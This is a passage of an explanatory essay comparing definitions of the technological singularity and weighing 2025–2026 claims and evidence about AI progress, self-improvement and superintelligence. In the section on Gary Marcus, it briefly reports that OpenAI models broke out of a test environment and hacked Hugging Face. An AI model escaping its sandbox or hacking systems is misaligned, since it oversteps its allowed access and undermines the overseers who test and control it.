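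Bostrom also considered a case in which engineers had mature nanotechnology, with machines that could assemble almost anything from molecules, but no superintelligence. He expected progress to be very fast by the standards of 1998, but he did not think there would be a singularity, because people would still face huge design problems and would need several years before they made most things this way. Several years was evidently too slow for him. Vinge's definition also excludes this transformation, but because it involves no greater-than-human mind. Kurzweil's could easily include it.

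### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools of thought, each with a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one:

- **Accelerating change**, which he associates with Kurzweil. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which allow people to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.
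- **Event horizon**, which he associates with Vinge. The core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence explosion**, which he associates with Good and himself. The core claim is that more intelligent minds can use their intelligence to increase it further. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, so that intelligence surges far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits.

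The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology would bring greater-than-human minds sooner, those minds could improve themselves, and a world they shaped would be strange. But the strong claims conflict, and Yudkowsky gives forecasts that extend Moore's law to 2099 as an example.

Suppose that machines as capable as people arrive at the start of 2029, and that computing speed doubles every two years. By 2099, after 35 doublings, computers will be about 34 billion times as fast. Someone who accepts the strong claim about accelerating change can predict that figure today. But if the machines design their own successors, progress should speed up as the machines do. In Yudkowsky's series from 1996, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, the same 35 doublings would be over before 2033. And if the future after 2029 is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can give a figure,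 since the machines might choose to stop making faster computers in 2035.

The strong event horizon claim, that we cannot predict what superhuman minds will do, also conflicts with the strong intelligence explosion claim, which predicts that they will keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits.

Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three schools into "Singularity paste". Keeping them separate helps with criticism as well as forecasting. A blogger responding to Anissimov's post about the schools observed in *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity* (2009) that critics often attack minor or secondary effects. People still use a similar division. In a passage quoted by a reader of his newsletter, More asks whether people can "maintain AC but avoid IE and a PH", apparently meaning accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon.

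But Yudkowsky was sorting arguments, not definitions. He held that a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion, and he dismissed some proposed meanings because they were only definitions. Ulam's sentence has no place in his scheme because it does not explain why human affairs could not continue. Anissimov's definition also fits poorly, because it describes an event but leaves open whether the new mind will improve itself or be unpredictable.

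Yudkowsky also wrote that "singularity" originally meant Vinge's event horizon. Anissimov, his colleague at a small institute, called a different meaning original, though both wanted to clear up the confusion.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg tried to list the meanings that writers actually use. The right-hand column of this table compares his list with the four authors.

| Meaning | What it refers to | Closest match among the four |
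|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth in technology | Kurzweil |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more | Kurzweil's explanation of acceleration |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Vinge's argument for rapid progress |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates a smarter-than-human mind | Vinge and Anissimov |
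| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future | Vinge's and Kurzweil's reasons for the name |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | Ulam's sentence |
| Complexity disaster | A more connected world becomes unstable and reaches a crisis | Von Neumann's 1955 essay |
| Inflexion point | Progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down | None |
| Infinite progress | Something grows to infinity in a finite time | None |

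The list separates Ulam's sentence from von Neumann's 1955 essay, although many writers treat them as one view. It also includes nearly opposite meanings. For Kurzweil, progress keeps getting faster after the singularity, whereas the inflexion-point meaning places the singularity at the moment when progress is fastest. Sandberg mentions a study of the history of physics that puts the midpoint of progress in that field around 1925, which would be the singularity of physics under the inflexion-point meaning.

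A phase transition need not be unique either. Sandberg describes Hanson's attempt to model the history of the world economy as three periods of steady growth, in which output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The shifts between these periods were fast compared with the growth before them, so on this account several singularities have already happened. None of them counts as a singularity under Vinge's or Anissimov's definition, because humans remained the most intelligent beings throughout.

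Sandberg thinks Ulam's sentence and Good's argument share the theme of accelerated technological change leading to a rapid transition that challenges the human condition. This summary makes the two passages sound more alike than they are. Ulam does not say the transition will be rapid, and the acceleration in Good's argument begins only after somebody builds the first ultraintelligent machine.

### Where the schemes put Vinge

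Bostrom attributed all three of his claims to Vinge, whereas Yudkowsky and the Alignment Forum's reference page put Vinge only in the event horizon school. Sandberg first lists Vinge under prediction horizon, but adds that the 1993 essay uses the term "singularity" in several senses. Sandberg later describes the essay's argument for faster progress as a restatement of Good's intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a 2016 report for the Sapience Project think tank, Eden puts Vinge with Good among those who expect an intelligence explosion.

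Each classification of Vinge has some support in his writing. His definition fits the emergence of superintelligence, a meaning that Sandberg credits only to the Singularity Institute. His argument that progress will speed up relies on an intelligence explosion, and he chose the word "singularity" because of the event horizon. Yudkowsky's classification, which puts Vinge in the event horizon school, is the most misleading guide to his definition. If people could predict what a smarter-than-human mind would do, its arrival would still be a singularity by Vinge's definition, but it would refute the school's strong claim.

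Other writers combine all these elements into one definition. An article on the University of Sydney website attributes to Vinge "a precise meaning" in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, begins improving itself, and sets off an acceleration that people can no longer predict or control. Vinge expected something like this, but he also allowed the greater mind to be an enhanced human or a network that included people, and he did not make self-improvement a condition. The article turns his expectations into requirements, which makes his singularity much harder to reach.

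### Whether serious accounts share three features

Eden thinks the accounts are more alike than their critics suppose. After years of organising conferences and editing a book on the subject, he concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features, which he writes as an equation: "Singularity = Acceleration + Discontinuity + Superintelligence".

Ulam's sentence describes acceleration and a point beyond which human affairs cannot continue, which could count as a discontinuity. It does not mention superintelligence, so Eden's equation excludes it. Eden could reply that the sentence also gives no date, so it is not an account of a singularity by mid-century. The exclusion is still odd, because he traces the modern term to von Neumann and quotes this sentence as the "canonical definition" when he explains discontinuity.

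Kurzweil's 2005 definition includes acceleration but does not require superintelligence, though he certainly expects it. Whether it includes a discontinuity is also doubtful, because he thinks history will only appear to rupture while the underlying trend continues smoothly. Vinge and Anissimov define the singularity entirely, or almost entirely, by superintelligence, and they expect acceleration and discontinuity to result from it.

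"Acceleration" also means different things in different accounts. Eden describes a rising curve that leads to a discontinuity, the same order as in Ulam's sentence. In Anissimov's account, the new mind comes first and then speeds up progress, so the curve need not rise beforehand.

Eden uses "discontinuity" loosely too. He first describes it as a turning point in history, then compares it to an event horizon that people cannot see past, and also suggests that ordinary IQ scores would become meaningless. These need not happen together, since a society can pass a turning point that everyone foresaw, and an intelligence test can stop working without any change in society. The equation therefore seems more unified than the accounts it summarises.

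An earlier version, by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) in *Singularity Hypotheses*, left out superintelligence and defined the singularity as an event or phase that radically changes human civilisation. Thorstad restates their account as accelerating growth in some quantity that leads to a discontinuity in human history. Eden later explained that he had taken superintelligence to be implied. Without that assumption, the quantity could be technological progress in general, and the formula would fit Ulam's sentence well. It would also fit Kurzweil's definition, apart from the doubt about discontinuity, but not Anissimov's, which requires no growth beforehand.

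The 2016 equation works better as a summary of what Vinge and Kurzweil predicted than as a definition. It would also exclude some events that Vinge and Anissimov would clearly call singularities. Eden discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who expects acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason why this step should matter more than earlier ones in the growth of complexity. Eden treats this as a powerful argument against a singularity, although what Chaisson predicts meets Anissimov's definition of one.

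### The case for dropping the concept

In 2023 a philosopher argued in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* that people should stop looking for the right definition and abandon the concept. His argument is a trilemma:

1. The concept of a technological singularity has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all.
2. If the sense is literal, a singularity is an artefact of mathematics that probably never occurs in nature.
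3. If the sense is metaphorical, the evidence does not settle whether a singularity is coming.
4. If there is no sense, it is meaningless to claim that a singularity is near or that people should prepare for one.

He illustrates the literal sense with water going down a drain. A rough formula gives the water's speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre, which makes the speed infinite at the centre. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so the formula must leave something out. He thinks a formula predicting infinite intelligence would be wrong in the same way.

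People sometimes take the word "singularity" literally. *Machines of Loving Grace* explains Kurzweil's singularity as the point where a mathematical function, the rate of progress, breaks down, but then describes the trend as exponential, and an exponential function has no such point. The philosopher adds that Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones fits a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2029, although Kurzweil rejects infinities. One researcher who studied this curve and similar ones interprets such dates as inflexion points, after which the pace of change should slow.

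For the metaphorical sense, the philosopher relies on the similarity between exponential growth and the early part of an S-curve. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts in almost the same way but can never exceed 1,000. After five years they have reached 32 and 31, so the data would hardly distinguish them. After ten they are at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970. He argues that limited resources eventually bend natural growth into an S-curve, and that technology is unlikely to be an exception.

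This is a good objection to anyone who expects a singularity merely because a curve has been rising, but it does not show that the concept is defective. One has to understand a hypothesis to say that the evidence leaves it open, and the usual response to an open question is to look for more evidence. An S-curve can also level off very high. In the example, growth stops only after a thousandfold increase. If the ceiling for intelligence is far above the human level, growth can produce the minds Vinge described before it levels off.

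Chalmers had already suggested a middle position between the literal and metaphorical readings. He distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He used "singularity" in a moderate sense, which he considered the core of the idea, to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The philosopher replies that there is no middle sense, because either the process reaches infinity, which is impossible, or the word is a metaphor and the problem of evidence returns.

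A metaphor can supply a name without supplying the definition. A computer virus is not alive, but the term still has a meaning because programmers have defined it, and computer viruses still exist. Chalmers also defines what he means by "singularity", and his argument depends on whether intelligent machines can design better ones, not on whether past growth was exponential. His premises may be false, but an S-curve in some other field is weak evidence against them.

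Vinge's forecast of a singularity is testable because it has a deadline. It is fairer to call Ulam's sentence and Kurzweil's 2005 definition vague, since neither specifies how much human life must change.

The philosopher allows that people might build machines with superhuman intelligence even if talk of a singularity is nonsense. Vinge and Anissimov would call building such machines the singularity, so his conclusion rejects only their name for it. He would prefer plain descriptions, and compares writers who give "singularity" new meanings to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who makes words mean whatever he likes. Although anyone may define a technical term, he has a reasonable case for using other terms when several writers define the same one differently.

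### Other words for the same events

According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, people have used "singularity" inconsistently, and AI alignment researchers no longer use it much. Sandberg reports that the word has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, because they assume a singularity must involve an infinity. Eden blames popular films for linking the word with killer robots, and notes that some authors now distance themselves from it for this reason.

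The term "intelligence explosion" has the advantage of naming a mechanism. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) distinguishes it from a general speedup in technology or the economy, which people often call a singularity. His example is Hanson's model of an economy run by computer copies of human brains. Because people could copy skilled workers as easily as software, output might double every few months, even if no worker were smarter than an existing human. Kurzweil could call this a singularity if it changed life deeply enough, but it would not be an intelligence explosion. Whether Vinge would call it a singularity would depend on whether the copies ran fast enough to count as "weak superhumanity".

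Yudkowsky also compares the process to a nuclear reactor to explain what would make it explosive. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to fewer. In the first reactor, in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asks whether an improvement in a machine's intelligence would likewise lead to more than one further improvement of similar size. He calls the possible results an "intelligence fizzle", an "intelligence combustion" that gradually speeds up the economy, and an "intelligence explosion". He warns that minds need not behave like uranium, but his terms at least clarify what people disagree about.

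"Superintelligence", the word Anissimov used in 2009, refers to a kind of mind, however it came about. "Takeoff" describes the speed of the transition, so people can discuss speed separately too. For instance, AISafety.info notes that a hard takeoff does not require machines to improve themselves, and that Christiano expects an intelligence explosion but predicts a slow takeoff.

AISafety.info warns that the meanings of the newer terms also overlap and change. Chalmers, for example, uses "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* does the same, but defends only a moderate version of the idea. It considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improving AI could change enough in a short time to matter for safety.

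"Singular" is meanwhile being used again in something close to its mathematical sense. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reserves "singular growth" for growth that heads towards infinity at a finite date. It identifies other kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but stay finite at every date, and finds that singular growth requires the time needed for each round of improvement to approach zero quickly. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without singular growth, and a singularity in Vinge's sense could happen without either.

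## The definitions tested on imagined and real cases

An event can be a singularity under one definition and not under another. The table shows whether each of five cases counts as a singularity under each definition. It uses Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's definition.

| Case | Ulam's sentence | Vinge | Kurzweil (2005) | Anissimov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A greater-than-human mind exists, but the economy grows at its old pace | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes, unless faster progress is a condition |
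| Progress becomes extremely fast with no mind above the human level | Probably | No | Yes, if life changes deeply and irreversibly | No |
| A nuclear war ends human affairs as we know them | Yes, if technology was leading to it | No | No | No |
| The Industrial Revolution, seen from 1700 | Yes in its results, though few saw it coming | No | Doubtful | No |
| Superhuman systems arrive gradually and behave largely as forecast | If human affairs change enough | Yes | If the change is fast and deep enough | Yes |

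Suppose a laboratory builds a mind that outthinks every human, but the world economy keeps growing at about 3% a year. Vinge's singularity has happened, because his definition requires only that technology has created such a mind. Anissimov's definition probably applies too, although his prediction that superintelligence would have a huge impact would have failed. Under von Neumann's and Kurzweil's definitions, the answer depends on how people live, and economic growth is a poor guide to that. Sanders reports that Altman, on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, expected AI to make things so cheap that GDP might fall while the quality of life rose a lot. If a free program replaced most paid legal advice, for example, people would spend less on lawyers and get more advice.

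Suppose that engineers run a million programs, each about as able as a good human engineer and no faster, and that together the programs make a century's progress in five years. Kurzweil's definition fits if daily life changes deeply and permanently, and Ulam's sentence probably fits too. Vinge's definition does not fit unless the programs together count as one superhuman mind, which his network route allows. That reading seems too loose, because an aircraft manufacturer can already design planes that no single person could, yet few people would call the company a superhuman mind. Anissimov's list excludes human-driven progress, and here machines do the work, but his definition still does not fit because none of the programs has greater-than-human intelligence.

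A nuclear war could end human affairs as we know them within hours. It would fit Ulam's sentence if accelerating technology led to it, as von Neumann feared in 1955, but an asteroid that did the same damage would not count. The war would not fit Kurzweil's definition, because it would destroy technology instead of speeding it up. Vinge thought nuclear war might prevent a singularity, whereas under Ulam's sentence the war itself could be one.

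The Industrial Revolution partly fits von Neumann's definition. In 1700 most Europeans worked on the land, and news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. Two centuries later the industrial countries had railways, telegraphs and factory towns, and human affairs as people in 1700 knew them had not continued there. But in Ulam's account of von Neumann's view, progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, and hardly anyone in 1700 could have noticed this one approaching. Kurzweil's definition is harder to apply. The change was deep and irreversible, and on Hanson's figures the world economy came to double more than a hundred times as fast as before. By Kurzweil's own rough test, however, it was too slow, because Victorian engineers could still follow technical progress with unaided brains. The Industrial Revolution does not meet Vinge's or Anissimov's definition, because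 both require greater-than-human intelligence and steam engines surpassed people only in strength.

If superhuman systems arrive over several decades and behave largely as people forecast, their arrival still counts as a singularity under Vinge's and Anissimov's definitions, as it does in Bostrom's similar case. Anissimov's "discrete technological milestone" may be hard to date, because the systems could overtake people in one skill after another. Under Kurzweil's definition, an arrival over thirty years would probably be fast enough to count, but one over two hundred years would not. Altman has suggested that something like this gradual arrival is already happening.

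### What Altman and Musk have claimed

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The essay does not define the singularity, but most of it resembles Kurzweil's account. Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and says that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He expects that some people will eventually "plug in" to machines. No point on an exponential curve is special, so nothing on his curve corresponds to the event horizon he says humanity has passed.

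Altman also writes as if he can see quite far ahead. He forecasts systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and says robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and people to still love their families and swim in lakes. He imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who would think many modern people have fake jobs, and he expects people to adapt to the coming changes as they have before.

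Fortune (2025) took "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman made the weaker claim that AI was helping people to build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *Thanks For the Memos* that Altman's essay tried to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. He and Altman disagree about whether the singularity will be gentle, which none of the four definitions specifies.

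Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had used the same metaphor in February 2025, when he posted, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’*, he meant the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, which is close to Vinge's definition. By January 2026 he was saying that "we have entered the technological singularity", and LaPresse (2026) reports that he compared it to an event horizon because it was "a point of no return". Vinge had borrowed a different property of black holes, that nobody outside can see in. An event can be irreversible without being hidden from view, as when someone jumps off a diving board and can still see the water. Of the four definitions, only Kurzweil's explicitly requires irreversibility.

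A month later, Musk called a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). Vinge thought a network might "wake up", but programs exchanging messages are not much evidence that one has.

Altman said in July 2026 that we are in the singularity and in December that we are on its eve. Both cannot be true in the same sense unless the singularity was reversed in between. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the December interview, which makes his meaning clearer. Altman described AI making discoveries at an "incredible rate". He thought the order of the inventions would probably be very unpredictable but that "the trend seems certain", which is the distinction Kurzweil drew when he compared inventions to molecules in a gas. He also wanted limits on how much more intelligent than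 people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future." This is Vinge's worry, that foresight fails when the gap between minds grows too wide. Altman then gave something like Kurzweil's answer, saying that the limits need not last forever because people will get smarter too.

### Researchers who dispute the claim

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, replied to Altman's July remark. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the executives has defined the word, and then rejects the claim under several definitions:

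- If the singularity means losing control of technology, people can still switch AI off. OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, but Marcus points out that people had started the test and had left out the usual safeguards.
- If it means merging with machines, as Kurzweil now says, brain–computer interfaces are nowhere near good enough.
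- If it means that nobody can see into the future any more, Marcus thinks this has not happened either.
- If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, he lists ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and counts at most two that existing systems can.

Marcus also notes that some employers who had replaced staff with AI were rehiring. This is good evidence that working life had changed less than those employers had claimed, so it counts against a singularity in Kurzweil's or Ulam's sense. It is weak evidence about a singularity in Vinge's sense, because a company may still need staff even if a superhuman mind exists elsewhere. Marcus's count of two is probably older than the mathematical results of that autumn.

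People who agree on a definition of the singularity can still disagree about whether it has begun. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that two South African experts accepted the same test but reached different conclusions.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, known for work on the stability of black holes, uses the event horizon to represent a machine that can improve itself without people. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) considers three systems that partly fit this description. AlphaZero improved at chess and Go by playing against itself, but people had designed its learning method. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own coding software and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve has proposed changes to algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman accepts that the last two improve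 some of their own machinery, but sees no self-sustaining acceleration in any of the three. He compares them to laboratory work on the origin of life, where chemists can make many components of a cell but cannot get them to sustain one another.

The comparison shows why the parts shouldn't be mistaken for the whole. It is weaker evidence of how long the rest will take, because an engineer can copy a program and try again in minutes, while a chemist can't do that with a cell. It also applies more to Good's mechanism than to Vinge's definition, because a machine that exceeded every human but never redesigned itself would still be a singularity for Vinge.

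### Whether AI is improving faster

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published data on how well the company's models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that measuring this is the best way to follow progress in AI, because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely options.

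In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models, tested on OpenAI code that was not in their training data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%.

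This looks like a jump in the rate of progress, but people disagree about its cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary human research then arrived all at once. If so, the rate should fall again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

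Perplexity also misses many improvements. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly in other ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because o3 had more training by trial and error. The opposite problem has since appeared, as the break in the perplexity data does not show up in two broader indexes of capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning.

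The trends in those broader indexes have also had breaks. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. It compared several curves, including a hyperbolic one, and two straight lines meeting at a corner fitted best. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so each company sped up once. Repeated jumps could still amount to lasting acceleration, but two companies making the same jump at different times is much weaker evidence for it.

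None of these measurements shows that Kurzweil's singularity has begun, because his definition concerns technology as a whole and its effects on human life. A model could get much better at predicting code while hospitals, houses and roads stayed the same. The measurements don't test Vinge's or Anissimov's definition either, because nobody has established what perplexity would correspond to a mind greater than a human's.

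### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The evidence that AI can do AI research is more direct. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model got eight open-ended research problems and up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. A separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments, so a model could not score well just by programming well. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions.

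The main measure is how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 20 hours and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, although the uncertainty was large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

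The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without speeding up, so recent models were mostly reaching good answers sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found that every component already existed in the research literature. The human experts invented nothing new on these problems either, so this does not distinguish the models from people. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, which is closer to real research, the efficiency of two models they tested fell by about half.

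Jaffe and Sherburn use "singularity" in another sense. They put their result into an existing forecasting model, where a "taste-only singularity" means that each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes faster than the last, only because AI gets better at choosing experiments. Adding their result raised the probability of this from 51% to 88%. This is Yudkowsky's series of shrinking intervals, and it matches none of the four definitions. The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and that abilities TasteVal does not measure, such as picking a problem worth solving, improve just as quickly. In a second model, the process sustained itself under most assumptions if AI ran the whole laboratory, but much less easily if a third of research spending still went to humans.

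A METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimates that this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, far short of eight times.

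Vinge and Anissimov expected a greater mind to speed up research. In this case, research seems to have sped up before such a mind existed, through systems that work under human direction and exceed people only in some respects. Anissimov would probably have called this human-driven progress.

### Whether any AI exceeds the ablest humans

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can develop a singularity from a smooth start. Klainerman reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts, including work on the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of that hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Generations of leading mathematicians had failed to solve either problem, so AI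 has clearly done things in finding proofs that the best humans could not.

Klainerman answers that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Early in the nineteenth century, Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions, and this idea transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has not yet done work like Galois's. Almost no human mathematician meets that standard, but Vinge's definition compares machines with the ablest humans. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would reach that standard within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs.

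Results outside mathematics are more uneven. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models were quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that this progress was becoming harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports.

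The singularity had therefore not happened by December 2026 under Vinge's 2007 wording, which requires a mind to surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". His looser 1993 wording, "greater-than-human intelligence", makes the answer more debatable, because he never said how many abilities a mind may lack. It is also not obvious that 10,000 agents working on one problem are a single mind, though Vinge's network route would allow it. Anissimov's definition has the same difficulties. The proofs matter to Ulam's sentence and Kurzweil's definition only through their effects, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not by itself change how most people live.

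### How far ahead people can see

Current forecasts disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive this decade. In the forecasting model that Jaffe and Sherburn used, the median date for superintelligence was mid-2030, just before the end of Vinge's window. Their result moved that date to late 2028. In Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, AI does 99% of AI research by about 2032. Marcus thinks superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade.

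The forecasts disagree partly because they are about different events. Kwa's model concerns AI research alone, while a superintelligence would outdo people in other fields too. But even complete disagreement about dates would not confirm Vinge's claim that the future after a singularity is unknowable, because people can disagree about when an event will happen and still agree about its effects.

Forecasts of details have a mixed record. Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026 came true, but Yudkowsky, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, responded to OpenAI's perplexity data by writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. A smooth curve can be fairly predictable even when its practical consequences are not. Von Neumann observed in 1955 that this was true of earlier technology, so it is not a sign that a singularity has begun.

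Altman's uncertainty in December was mostly about speed. He found it hard to say whether the coming models would achieve a hundred years' worth of progress, a thousand, "or something else", and he would not make a confident prediction about 2029.
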